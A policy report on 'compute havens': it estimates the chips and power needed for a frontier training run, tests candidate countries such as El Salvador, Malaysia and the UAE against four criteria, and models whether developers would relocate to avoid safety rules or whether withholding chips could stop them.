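# Compute havens: countries that would host frontier AI development without safety rules, and whether withholding chips could stop them

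## The chips, training runs and rules involved

A compute haven is a country that hosts computing on the scale that the most capable AI models require and deliberately does not impose the safety and security rules that other states do. Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, uses the term, modelled on "tax haven", in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025. The paper argues that the few states controlling the supply of advanced AI chips could refuse them to such a country. No country yet fully fits the description, so much of the debate is about what might happen. The projection does rest on facts that can be checked: how many chips a large model takes, how far US law can restrict a chip made in Taiwan, which AI rules apply to a developer working abroad, and where the chips are today.

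### Chips, data centres and training

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations in parallel. Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors of the latest generations, the kind that US export controls cover. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading ones. Because chips differ so much in speed, statistics usually convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing each chip's peak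 rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's.

The chips sit in data centres. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings close together, usually within 10 km, that share an owner or operator and run AI hardware. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that machines training a model together should be within 30 metres of the core of the network. It also points out that training does not depend on fast connections to users. Cheap and plentiful electricity therefore matters more than being near a city, and the data centre can be almost anywhere, which is what makes compute havens plausible.

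In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training takes more compute than any other step of development. A frontier training run uses about as much compute as the largest runs of its time, or more, so the amount required rises every year. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

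*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments focus on controlling chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Large clusters are also hard to hide, and only a few firms can make the chips. The paper also notes that chip controls would miss some specialised systems that could be dangerous while needing little compute.

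### A worked example

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the 2025 estimate by Epoch AI for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the institute lists it as the largest known training run. Suppose that a developer wants to finish such a run in 100 days on H100s. Each chip has a rated speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Assume that 40% of the rated speed turns into useful work, which gives 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips is then the total work divided by the work that one chip can do:

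5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 146,000 chips

At the 2022 release price, the chips alone would cost about $5 billion. Patel and colleagues allow 1,389 watts of power per H100, about twice the chip's own 700-watt rating, because they include the rest of the server, storage and network switches. At about 1.4 kW each, 146,000 chips need about 200 MW. Epoch AI typically multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.3 to account for cooling and electrical losses, which would bring the whole site to roughly 265 MW, about as much as 250,000 American homes use.

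The estimate of 146,000 chips depends on how long training lasts and how much useful work each chip does. A developer willing to train for 200 days instead of 100 would need only 73,000. A developer who gets more out of each chip also needs fewer, and xAI may have done so. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 102,500 chips running for 100 days, each doing some 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The institute warns that its figures rely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". The evidence supports only a rough range of 100,000 to 150,000 chips for a 100-day run.

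Newer hardware needs less power for the same computing capacity, but the principle is largely unchanged. According to Epoch AI's tracker, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents in 824 MW of computing equipment. At that ratio, the capacity in the example would draw about 120 MW rather than 200 MW.

The example also leaves out most of what a laboratory does, because Epoch AI's figures for a model's training compute cover only the final run, not the experiments before it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The number above would be enough for a country that hosted only the final run, but hosting a whole frontier laboratory would take several times as much. By the explorer's median estimates,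 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for all purposes at the end of 2025, and xAI, the smallest of the five developers covered, was using about 615,000.

No public estimate of training compute exists for the closed models of 2026. Even for 2025 models, the figures can be little more than informed guesses. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the number "Speculative". It also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 730,000 H100s for 100 days. This is an extrapolation, and individual models depart from the trend. GPT-5, for example, took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

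### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An export control starts as a licence requirement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, lists controlled goods and the destinations for which they need a licence. A firm that wants to ship a listed good to one of those destinations has to apply, and the bureau can refuse the licence or grant it, with or without conditions.

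Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is about three times the main threshold of 4,800 in the October 2023 version of the bureau's rules, which also set a lower threshold for chips with high performance relative to their area.

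The list of restricted destinations has grown too. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about an earlier round of these rules, the compute researcher Lennart Heim said that the first controls covered China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under arms embargoes, and that the 2023 revision added more, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Policy towards third countries has kept changing since then, with another US rule in November 2026.

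US export controls also cover some goods that never pass through the United States. They would be of limited use otherwise, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a finished server can travel directly from Asia to the Gulf. The foreign direct product rule puts a good made abroad under US export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Leading chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so their output qualifies. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies only if the seller also knows that they are bound for a listed country, or for a company headquartered in certain of those countries. A Taiwanese seller then needs an American licence, just as a Californian one would, and a foreign firm that ignores the requirement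 risks fines and the loss of its own American supplies.

This gives the US government a legal way to restrict a haven's chip orders even when the buyer, seller and factory are all outside the United States. The government would first have to add the haven to the list.

### The rules a developer might want to escape

Different rules on frontier AI require developers to notify the authorities, test their models, secure them against theft, submit to outside audits, or get approval before release. No jurisdiction imposes all of these requirements in full.

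The European Union's AI Act covers the first three. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". Grok 4 was trained with fifty times that amount. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act does not require routine outside audits, though the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

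California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and use outside assessors. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require an audit or state approval before a release. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the institute's extrapolation gives around 30 by the start of 2027.

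China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register the service before they launch it. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a developer trying to escape it might have very different motives from one trying to avoid tests for dangerous capabilities.

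How much a haven could offer developers depends largely on what triggers each rule. The European duties apply when a model is placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and wherever the chips ran. China's measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt developers who offer none. A company that trained its model in a haven and then sold it in Paris or Shanghai would therefore still be subject to the rules there. California's law applies to the developer and contains no test of where training took place, so a company that stayed in San Francisco would not escape it by moving the training run to a haven.

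Fewer rules depend on where a model is trained. One example is China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023. They require institutions to put certain research through expert review, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Most other laws that depend on location are ordinary ones on construction, power and the environment. For now, a haven could be most useful to a developer who keeps a model for internal use or sells it only in lightly regulated markets. That would change if a large state began to license training runs.

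### Who hosts AI compute and who owns it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the newest estimates by country, made in October 2026 from customs records and domestic production data. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, an estimated 72% had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count, added up the performance of individual systems and found similar shares, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The lower Chinese figure in the newer count may reflect different methods and poor Chinese data rather than a fall in China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been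 smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there.

The five largest sites in Epoch AI's tracker are all American. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, ten times the capacity in the worked example. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The tracker covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so it could have missed a large site.

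Most rich democracies have little AI computing power. In *The Compute Coalition* (June 2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put the European Union's share below 5% and judged that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together had less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. They found no major known concentration of operating AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Among third countries, Malaysia already has large sites in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. Elsewhere in South-East Asia, the evidence often comes from company announcements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists announced private projects in Thailand and the Philippines, but these are weak evidence of how many chips are running.

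Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent it from these companies and a few others, so a developer that wanted to move its training runs to another country would often need its compute provider to move with it.

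Chips installed abroad may well belong to an American company, in which case the host government is not the only one with power over them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States by the nationality of their operators. They conclude that the US government could regulate chips already installed abroad through the American companies that run them, which controls on new exports cannot do. A data centre may therefore still be subject to foreign law, including any foreign safety rules that the host country had hoped to avoid.

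## What counts as a compute haven

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term "compute haven" in two passages without defining it. The first is in his proposal to sell advanced chips only to states with certified safety rules. He predicts that states in such an agreement would not tolerate another state that "plans to set itself up as an insecure 'compute haven'". He compares such a haven to a tax haven and asks why member states would export chips to a place that undercut their security, regulation and competitiveness. The second passage describes a "third party country" that makes itself an "unregulated" compute haven.

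"Insecure" and "unregulated" mean different things, because a company can guard its model weights well in a country without AI rules, or badly in a country with strict ones. This report uses "unregulated" to define a haven, and counts security rules among the rules a haven lacks. Both passages also describe a state that sets itself up as a haven, which implies intention. Belfield does not call any real country a compute haven. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without an effective frontier AI regime, but only to say that they might resent limits on their access.

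### Four tests

A usable definition of a compute haven needs conditions that someone could check. Four such conditions follow from Belfield's wording and the comparison with tax havens, and a country has to meet all of them to qualify.

**Scale.** A compute haven has enough compute for frontier development. For a 2025 model, that meant roughly 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, available to one developer for about 100 days. The requirement rises every year, so a country that stops buying chips will eventually fall below it. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, but so many countries have enough to do so that the term "haven" would not be useful if it included them.

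Few countries come close to qualifying as a compute haven. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counted the data-centre regions of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. It found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had AI chips. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the H100, then the newest chip. The count is three years old, leaves out private clusters, and records which chips each region offered but not how many. It is still a fair guide to how few candidates there were before the recent building boom. The same paper explains that location matters because states can most easily enforce their laws on their own territory, so a government that hosts the chips can require an audit before training starts. A haven's government could do this but chooses not to.

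**Escape.** The work avoids a rule that would apply elsewhere. To check this, imagine the same developer training the same model for the same customers, with the chips in a stricter country. If the developer's legal duties would be the same, the work doesn't meet this condition. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the main European duties depend on where the model is marketed and California's depend on who develops it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points to Recital 22 of the EU's AI Act, which explains that the Act should also cover providers outside the EU when they intend their systems' output to be used there. The paper finds that this wording leaves room for argument. A company might have a person use the AI's output to make the decision that reaches Europe, then claim that the output used there was the person's. It could make that claim just as easily from Paris,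 so a haven gives it no advantage.

An escape can also be temporary. *AI regulation*, an article on regulatory competition, describes three steps. First, a government regulates. Companies then either comply or look for a way out, possibly in another jurisdiction. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. If it extends them, a country that meets the escape test today could fail it without changing its own laws.

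A compute haven lacks safety rules as a matter of policy, and its government presents this to developers as a reason to come. Most countries have no frontier AI law because nobody has tried to train a frontier model there, which is at most an oversight. Evidence of a deliberate policy would be a statute that exempts training, a contract that promises no future rules, or a minister who recruits developers on that basis. Cheap electricity and quick building permits do not count. Intent is hard to prove, since no government is likely to advertise itself as unsafe and many will advertise "clarity". One fair way to settle doubtful cases is to see how the government responds to a complaint. If it learns of a dangerous training run on its soil and refuses to act, it can no longer claim that its lack of rules is an oversight.

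A compute haven hosts frontier work by developers from other countries, who can rent its chips over a network without moving any staff there. Without this condition, any state that was lenient with its own companies would count as a haven, and the comparison with tax havens would no longer fit.

By the time a country meets all four tests, the chips are already in its data centres, and it is too late to refuse the first shipment. Supplier states that wanted to prevent a haven would have to make export licence decisions before all four tests were met, based on the country's offer and its orders for chips, and before any foreign developer arrived. Belfield's phrase "plans to set itself up" fits with acting at this earlier stage.

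### Other havens, and what has to be there

To escape a tax on profits or wealth through a tax haven, a company needs only a registered office, a bank account and perhaps a director in the country. A flag of convenience requires even less. A shipowner registers a vessel in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on crews, safety or tax, and the ship may never call at a port there. A compute haven for the worked example would need about 146,000 chips and a site drawing some 265 MW. Belfield's comparison fits the motive, since a small state gains business while others bear the harm. But his remedy has a chance because a compute haven, unlike a tax haven, depends on physical equipment that other countries could withhold.

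A pollution haven is closer in this respect, because a manufacturer has to physically move its factory to the country with weak environmental rules. But much of the factory's pollution harms people who live nearby, which gives the host government some reason to tighten its rules, whereas a model that helped someone build a weapon would endanger people everywhere. An importing country can also stop a factory's goods at customs, while a developer can send model weights abroad over a network.

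The data haven is the closest precedent in computing. HavenCo, a company founded in 2000, rented out servers on Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast whose occupants claim that it is an independent state. The service was meant to let customers escape laws on privacy, copyright, gambling and disclosure, and would have needed only a few racks of machines. No state recognised Sealand, and the fort lay within British territorial waters after Britain extended them in 1987. The servers also relied on fuel deliveries and a network link from land. HavenCo found few customers and had closed by 2008. A compute haven would also depend on outside supplies, but on a far larger scale.

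Two other kinds of place are easy to confuse with compute havens because the same chips turn up there. The first is a transit point for diversion, where traders evade export controls by moving chips through a country to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. This takes a warehouse and some paperwork, and the chips are not used before they leave. The second is a country that builds compute for its own hospitals, universities and ministries. It keeps and uses the chips, but does not help anyone escape export controls or safety rules. Its data centres could look exactly like a haven's in satellite images. Counting chips can therefore rule a country out, but identifying a haven also requires information about who uses the chips and under which rules.

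### Which rule the developer escapes

A definition of "haven" must also specify which rules companies can avoid there, because a country can be lax about some rules and strict about others. A safety haven, the subject of Belfield's argument, would free developers from duties to report, test or secure frontier models. An export-control haven lets a company use chips that it could not legally import at home. A Chinese company that rented chips abroad for this reason might obey every safety rule, in which case any harm would be to American policy towards China.

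The location of training already matters most in copyright law, because training involves copying and the law that applies depends on where the copying happens. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator that the English High Court decided in November 2025, Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Since 2019, Japan has allowed developers to copy works for data analysis, including for commercial purposes, unless the copying unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Japan is also one of the supplier states, so a coalition of those states against copyright havens would include one.

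Privacy havens are harder to build because privacy laws often protect a country's residents even when the company collecting their data is elsewhere. The European Union's data protection law, for example, can apply to a company outside the Union that offers services to people in it.

Warnings that developers will leave often blur these categories. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the industry's case against regulation, cites OpenAI's response to a British consultation on AI and copyright for the claim that researchers and investors will prefer places with "regulatory clarity". But a company that would train abroad to avoid a copyright suit might well not do so to avoid a safety test.

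### Candidates

The table applies the four tests to safety rules only. "Would-be haven" means a government makes the offer but lacks the chips or the customers.

| Case | Scale | Escape | Offer | Outside use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | Probably | Little today | No clear evidence | Yes | Not a safety haven; nearer to an export-control haven |
| United Arab Emirates | Close | Little today | Weak evidence | Yes, growing | Not a haven; has the means to become one |
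| El Salvador | No | Little today | Yes | None known at the frontier | Would-be haven |
| EU special compute zones (proposed) | Not built | No | No | Possible | Not a haven |
| Zones that write their own rules | No | Possible | Yes | Not for frontier AI | Would-be haven at most |
| Data centres at sea | No | Depends on the coastal or flag state | None known | No | Hypothetical |
| Data centres in orbit | No | Depends on the state of registry | None known | No | Hypothetical |
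| Data embassies | Depends on the host | Depends on the imported law | Usually no | Yes, by design | Not a haven, unless the imported law is lax |
| United States | Yes | Little today | Partly | Yes | Not a haven now; would be one if others licensed training |

#### Johor and the Emirates

Johor's large data centres serve foreign customers. They were built quickly. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found only one cloud region with AI chips in all of Malaysia, and its chips were of a type from 2017. Johor offers land, power and closeness to Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres for a time from 2019. Malaysia is not known to have promised to keep frontier training free of safety rules. Chinese firms have trained models in South-East Asia on chips that they could not import, so the relevant rules in Johor are American chip controls. Malaysia has moved towards enforcing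 these controls, and since July 2025 it has required permits for the export and transshipment of American AI chips.

The Emirates have larger plans and more money. The 2023 census found three cloud regions there and no AI chips in any of them, but a 2025 deal with the United States included plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Even the 200 MW planned for its first phase would roughly match the worked example. There is less evidence that the Emirates offer to host AI development without safety rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, industry witnesses often warn that founders and firms will leave for the United States, Dubai and other places that seem friendlier to innovation. These witnesses are arguing for lighter rules at home, and their testimony is about Dubai's reputation, so it doesn't show that Dubai exempts anyone from a safety duty. American companies will also operate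 part of the new capacity, and as Yi and colleagues pointed out, the US government can regulate chips abroad through such companies.

#### El Salvador: an offer without the chips

El Salvador's written law comes closest to passing the offer test. The *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), from the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, is a law to promote AI. *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI* (2025), a legal summary by law.co.il, describes its purpose as making the country attractive to developers. Article 15 allows both Salvadorans and foreigners to train AI in the country if they obey Salvadoran law. Article 17 makes compliance requirements mandatory only for systems that handle confidential, restricted or personal data.

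The liability shields in Article 19 go further. A developer on the national register is not liable for unintended harm from research or experiments, unless it has deployed the system commercially or directly interfered with users' rights. It is not liable when others misuse its tools, if it can show that it made reasonable efforts to meet the established standards. It is also not liable for the use of exported AI outside El Salvador, if it has complied with Salvadoran export law and the relevant international agreements. The last shield matters most for a haven, because the country would host the development while any harm would occur abroad.

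ANIA, the national AI agency, issued the implementing rules, *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025). Article 3 extends jurisdiction to any system trained, tuned, tested or run on infrastructure in El Salvador. Article 12 exempts systems in training from mandatory registration, even when they process sensitive data, unless the results feed into decisions about individual people. Companies are also exempt simply because they supply general-purpose models. The officials who wrote the rules had plainly considered training in El Salvador and chose to require very little of it.

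Article 19 of the rules would be the most serious obstacle to a safety inspection. It bars the agency from demanding source code, model architecture, weights or raw training data, and from ordering an outside audit of them. Enforcement is also lenient. A developer who breaks the rules first gets guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem, then a formal notice with technical help, then an order. The agency refers a case to other authorities only after serious and repeated violations.

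The rules still place some limits on developers, however. Developers must make reasonable efforts at responsible design and document known limitations. Data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply, so El Salvador is a poor candidate for a privacy haven. The agency may also take emergency measures against a clear and imminent risk of serious harm. In principle that could stop a dangerous training run, though officials would probably struggle to recognise one without access to the model. The exemptions also appear in a scheme mainly about automated decisions on credit, jobs and medical care. The text doesn't mention frontier models or catastrophic risk, so the drafters may simply have wanted investment and never considered the kind of model that worries Belfield.

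El Salvador is nowhere near the scale needed for frontier AI development. In November 2025 it opened a national laboratory with Nvidia B300 processors, a recent type of advanced AI chip, according to Infobae's *La ruta de Bukele para consolidar a El Salvador como potencia regional* (2026). The hardware came through Hydra Host, an American computing company, and El Salvador in English's *Why El Salvador's Sovereign AI Strategy Is Drawing Attention in Washington* (2026) reports that officials called it the first sovereign allocation of its kind. It is unclear how many chips the laboratory contains. In August 2026 the country added a cluster of DGX Sparks, which are desktop computers, for training local talent and testing models, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA DGX Spark Cluster* (2026).

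A larger project is still only a proposal. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce named a consortium led by Dell, with Nvidia technology, as one of 33 consortia it will promote to foreign buyers. Three days later, Revista E&N's *El Salvador* found no purchase contract or working facility in the public documents, and the offer did not yet specify its computing capacity. Two US public lenders are discussing finance for data centres, but neither has committed money, according to Revista E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*. Stacy Herbert, who heads El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office and speaks for the project, hopes construction will start in the first half of 2027.

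Power would be a constraint even if the country had the money and chips. It plans to use geothermal energy, and its two main geothermal plants have capacities of 95 MW and 110 MW, according to tucoschild's *Reprise*, a personal newsletter and so a weak source. Their combined 205 MW is less than the 265 MW that the site in the worked example would need. With newer chips, the same run would need about 156 MW including cooling, or about three-quarters of the plants' combined capacity.

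The planned compute is meant mainly for domestic use. Infobae's *Estados Unidos impulsa un proyecto de inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists policing, hospital records and tax collection among its uses, with some access for private firms. Diario Digital Cronio's *El Salvador se posiciona como pionero en inteligencia artificial soberana* reports that Herbert told a conference that other countries get stuck in bureaucracy while El Salvador moves at the pace of AI. That might attract a foreign developer, but it might appeal just as much to a health ministry buying software. For now, El Salvador's law as written would suit a haven, but the country has only the hardware of a small national computing programme. The US government is helping it to buy more.

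#### Special zones

A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different rules from those in the rest of the country. Whether one could shelter frontier AI development from safety rules depends on which rules it changes. CFG, a European think tank, has proposed an EU regulation that would require member states to set up "special compute zones", with common rules for AI data centres, energy infrastructure and security, to speed up construction. A developer in such a zone would get a quicker grid connection but would still have all its safety duties under the EU's AI Act.

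Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has let companies in regulated industries choose among foreign rulebooks or propose their own, and this has attracted experimental medicine. A zone like this could immediately make AI developers the same offer, though it would still need a power station and many chips. The host state could also end the arrangement. In September 2024, the Honduran Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for such zones. A developer planning a data centre worth billions of dollars might reasonably prefer a country with stable laws.

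#### At sea and in orbit

Moving a data centre offshore does not take it outside the law. Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, the coastal state's law applies. Out to 200 nautical miles, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that state the exclusive right to authorise and regulate artificial islands and commercial installations. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and other states' warships may board a ship with no nationality. A floating haven would therefore need a willing flag state. If Panama, say, registered computing barges without checking what they were used for, Panama would be the haven, even if the chips were never in Panama. Supplier states could still refuse to provide the hardware.

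Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object likewise keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. An operator would also need a launch, which only a few countries can provide. At present, orbital computing is too small by several orders of magnitude. Starcloud, an American start-up, put one H100 into orbit in November 2025. The worked example needs about 120 MW for computing equipment even with newer chips, roughly a thousand times the maximum output of the International Space Station's original solar arrays. Orbital havens may deserve attention if companies build the huge constellations that some of them propose.

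#### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to limit its own powers in favour of another state. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backup copies of government records in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in 2025 that would extend the idea to commercial computing by letting foreign governments and companies run data centres there under another country's law.

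A data embassy is close to the opposite of a haven, because a French company that moved to a French data embassy, for example, would still be subject to French rules. The arrangement could still be a haven if the imported law came from a state with no frontier AI rules, or if the host gave up its right to inspect and the other state did not inspect either. A supplier state could not detect this from the host's own laws, so it would have to read the agreement and find out whether anyone enforced it.

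#### The United States

The United States, which has the most compute of any country, is the most uncomfortable case because no federal statute there imposes binding safety rules on frontier training. Belfield listed it among the governments with a frontier AI policy, but Executive Order 14110 was in force at the time. The order placed requirements on developers whose training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) dates the order from October 2023 to January 2025. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

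Outsiders certainly use American compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say powerful chips are concentrated in the United States partly because developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to American data centres without losing much performance. There is also some evidence of an offer, since the administration deliberately revoked the order and presented this as removing a barrier to innovation. But it was mainly addressing American industry, and California's law still binds the largest developers in the state.

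The United States fails only the escape test, which keeps it out of the category. No other large power licenses frontier training runs, and the European duties would apply to any model placed on the European market, wherever it was trained. A company that trains in Texas therefore avoids very little that it would face in France. If the European Union began to require approval before a large training run on its territory, and the United States did not, American data centres would pass all four tests for European developers.

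Belfield's remedy would not work in that situation because it requires the haven to be a third country that depends on chips others control. American firms design most of the chips, and American law restricts their export. Taiwan could in theory refuse to ship chips to the United States, but it relies on American support for its defence.

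## Whether developers would move to escape rules

No frontier developer has publicly accepted El Salvador's offer. A haven needs both chips and developers willing to move there. Belfield assumes that some would move, and the industry assumes the same when it warns that strict rules will drive companies abroad. There is little direct evidence, because no country yet licenses training runs and developers have had few rules to escape. The best evidence comes from other industries and from AI developers who moved for a different reason.

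### The developer's sum

A developer gains by training in a haven if:

C + D > R + M + S + pL

The left side is what the developer would save by moving. C is the cost of complying with the rules at home, and D is the profit it would lose while waiting for permission. The right side is what moving would cost. R is the extra expense of working in the haven, M is the profit lost in markets that shut the model out, and S is the expected cost of weaker security. L is what the developer would lose if supplier states cut off its chips, and p is the probability that they do.

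The run of 146,000 chips for 100 days takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $1 billion at an assumed rent of $2.85 per chip-hour. The other prices and probabilities here are also assumptions. Suppose the finished model earns $200 million a month after running costs for twelve months, until a newer model replaces it. It would bring in $2.4 billion, or $1.4 billion after training costs.

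Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the cost of development but gives no figure. If it is 1% of the $1 billion training bill, the compliance cost C is $10 million. Each month of regulatory delay costs $200 million, because the delay does not postpone the date when rivals will overtake the model.

A site drawing 265 MW for 100 days uses about 636 million kWh, so electricity that is three cents per kWh cheaper in the haven would save only $19 million. Travel, extra staff and a second set of contracts could easily cost more than that, so R is assumed to be $50 million after the discount. If the haven adds five percentage points to the chance that someone steals the weights, and a theft would halve the model's earnings, S is $60 million. M is zero for now. L is $1.4 billion, the profit on one later model that the developer could not train.

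Moving therefore costs the developer $110 million, not counting any risk to its chip supply. The last column shows how likely a chip cut-off would have to be for the developer to prefer staying.

| Rule at home | Gain from moving | Cost before any chip loss | Developer stays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports, no waiting | $10 million | $110 million | Stays in any case |
| One-month wait | $210 million | $110 million | 7% |
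| Two-month wait | $410 million | $110 million | 21% |
| Six-month wait | $1.21 billion | $110 million | 79% |
| Training banned | $1.4 billion | $110 million | 92% |

On these numbers, the paperwork and testing that current laws require would not make a developer move. A long wait might, and a ban almost certainly would unless the developer expected to lose its chips. If a cut-off lasted for three generations of models instead of one, L would be $4.2 billion and the threshold for a two-month wait would fall from 21% to 7%.

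Belfield would eventually like regulators to approve some training runs in advance, which could delay development. He argues that companies already plan these runs at length and assess the risks themselves, so showing the assessment to a government would add little work. If the regulator reviewed the plans while the developer was still preparing, the delay, D, could be close to zero. However, regulators may not work that quickly.

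The calculation also depends on the haven having enough chips ready to rent. A developer that had to wait for a new data centre could easily lose more time than it saved.

M is above zero when a rule applies to the product, wherever it was developed. The European Union's duties work this way, so a developer saves nothing on them by moving. Suppose that Europe accounts for a fifth of the model's earnings, or $480 million. A developer that ignores the duties saves $10 million but puts that $480 million at risk.

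### What factories did

Economists have studied for decades whether manufacturers move to escape environmental rules. In *Trade, Growth, and the Environment*, Copeland and Taylor (2004) separated two claims that people often confuse. The pollution haven effect is that stricter rules in one place push some production elsewhere. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that freer trade sends dirty industry to the countries with the weakest rules. They found good evidence for the effect but little for the hypothesis.

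Early studies often found that environmental regulations had no effect on where industry located. Brunnermeier and Levinson (2004), in *Examining the Evidence on Environmental Regulations and Industry Location*, attributed this largely to the studies' methods. Many compared places at a single moment, and a region attractive to industry for other reasons may have both many factories and strict rules. Studies that followed the same places or industries over time, and so could account for their fixed advantages, generally found a moderate effect.

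Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, gives one of the clearer estimates of how regulation affects companies' investment abroad. The American Clean Air Act imposed stricter requirements in some counties than in others, so she compared multinational companies by how many of their plants it affected. The regulation led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. If they had been looking for the laxest rules, one would expect them to favour developing countries, but they did not.

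The effect can be larger for the industries that bear the highest costs. Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. For the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest, it attributed more than half of the growth in trade volume to higher regulatory costs. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review of the wider literature, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), concluded that the effects are real but small compared with those of transport costs, nearby demand, skilled workers and existing plants.

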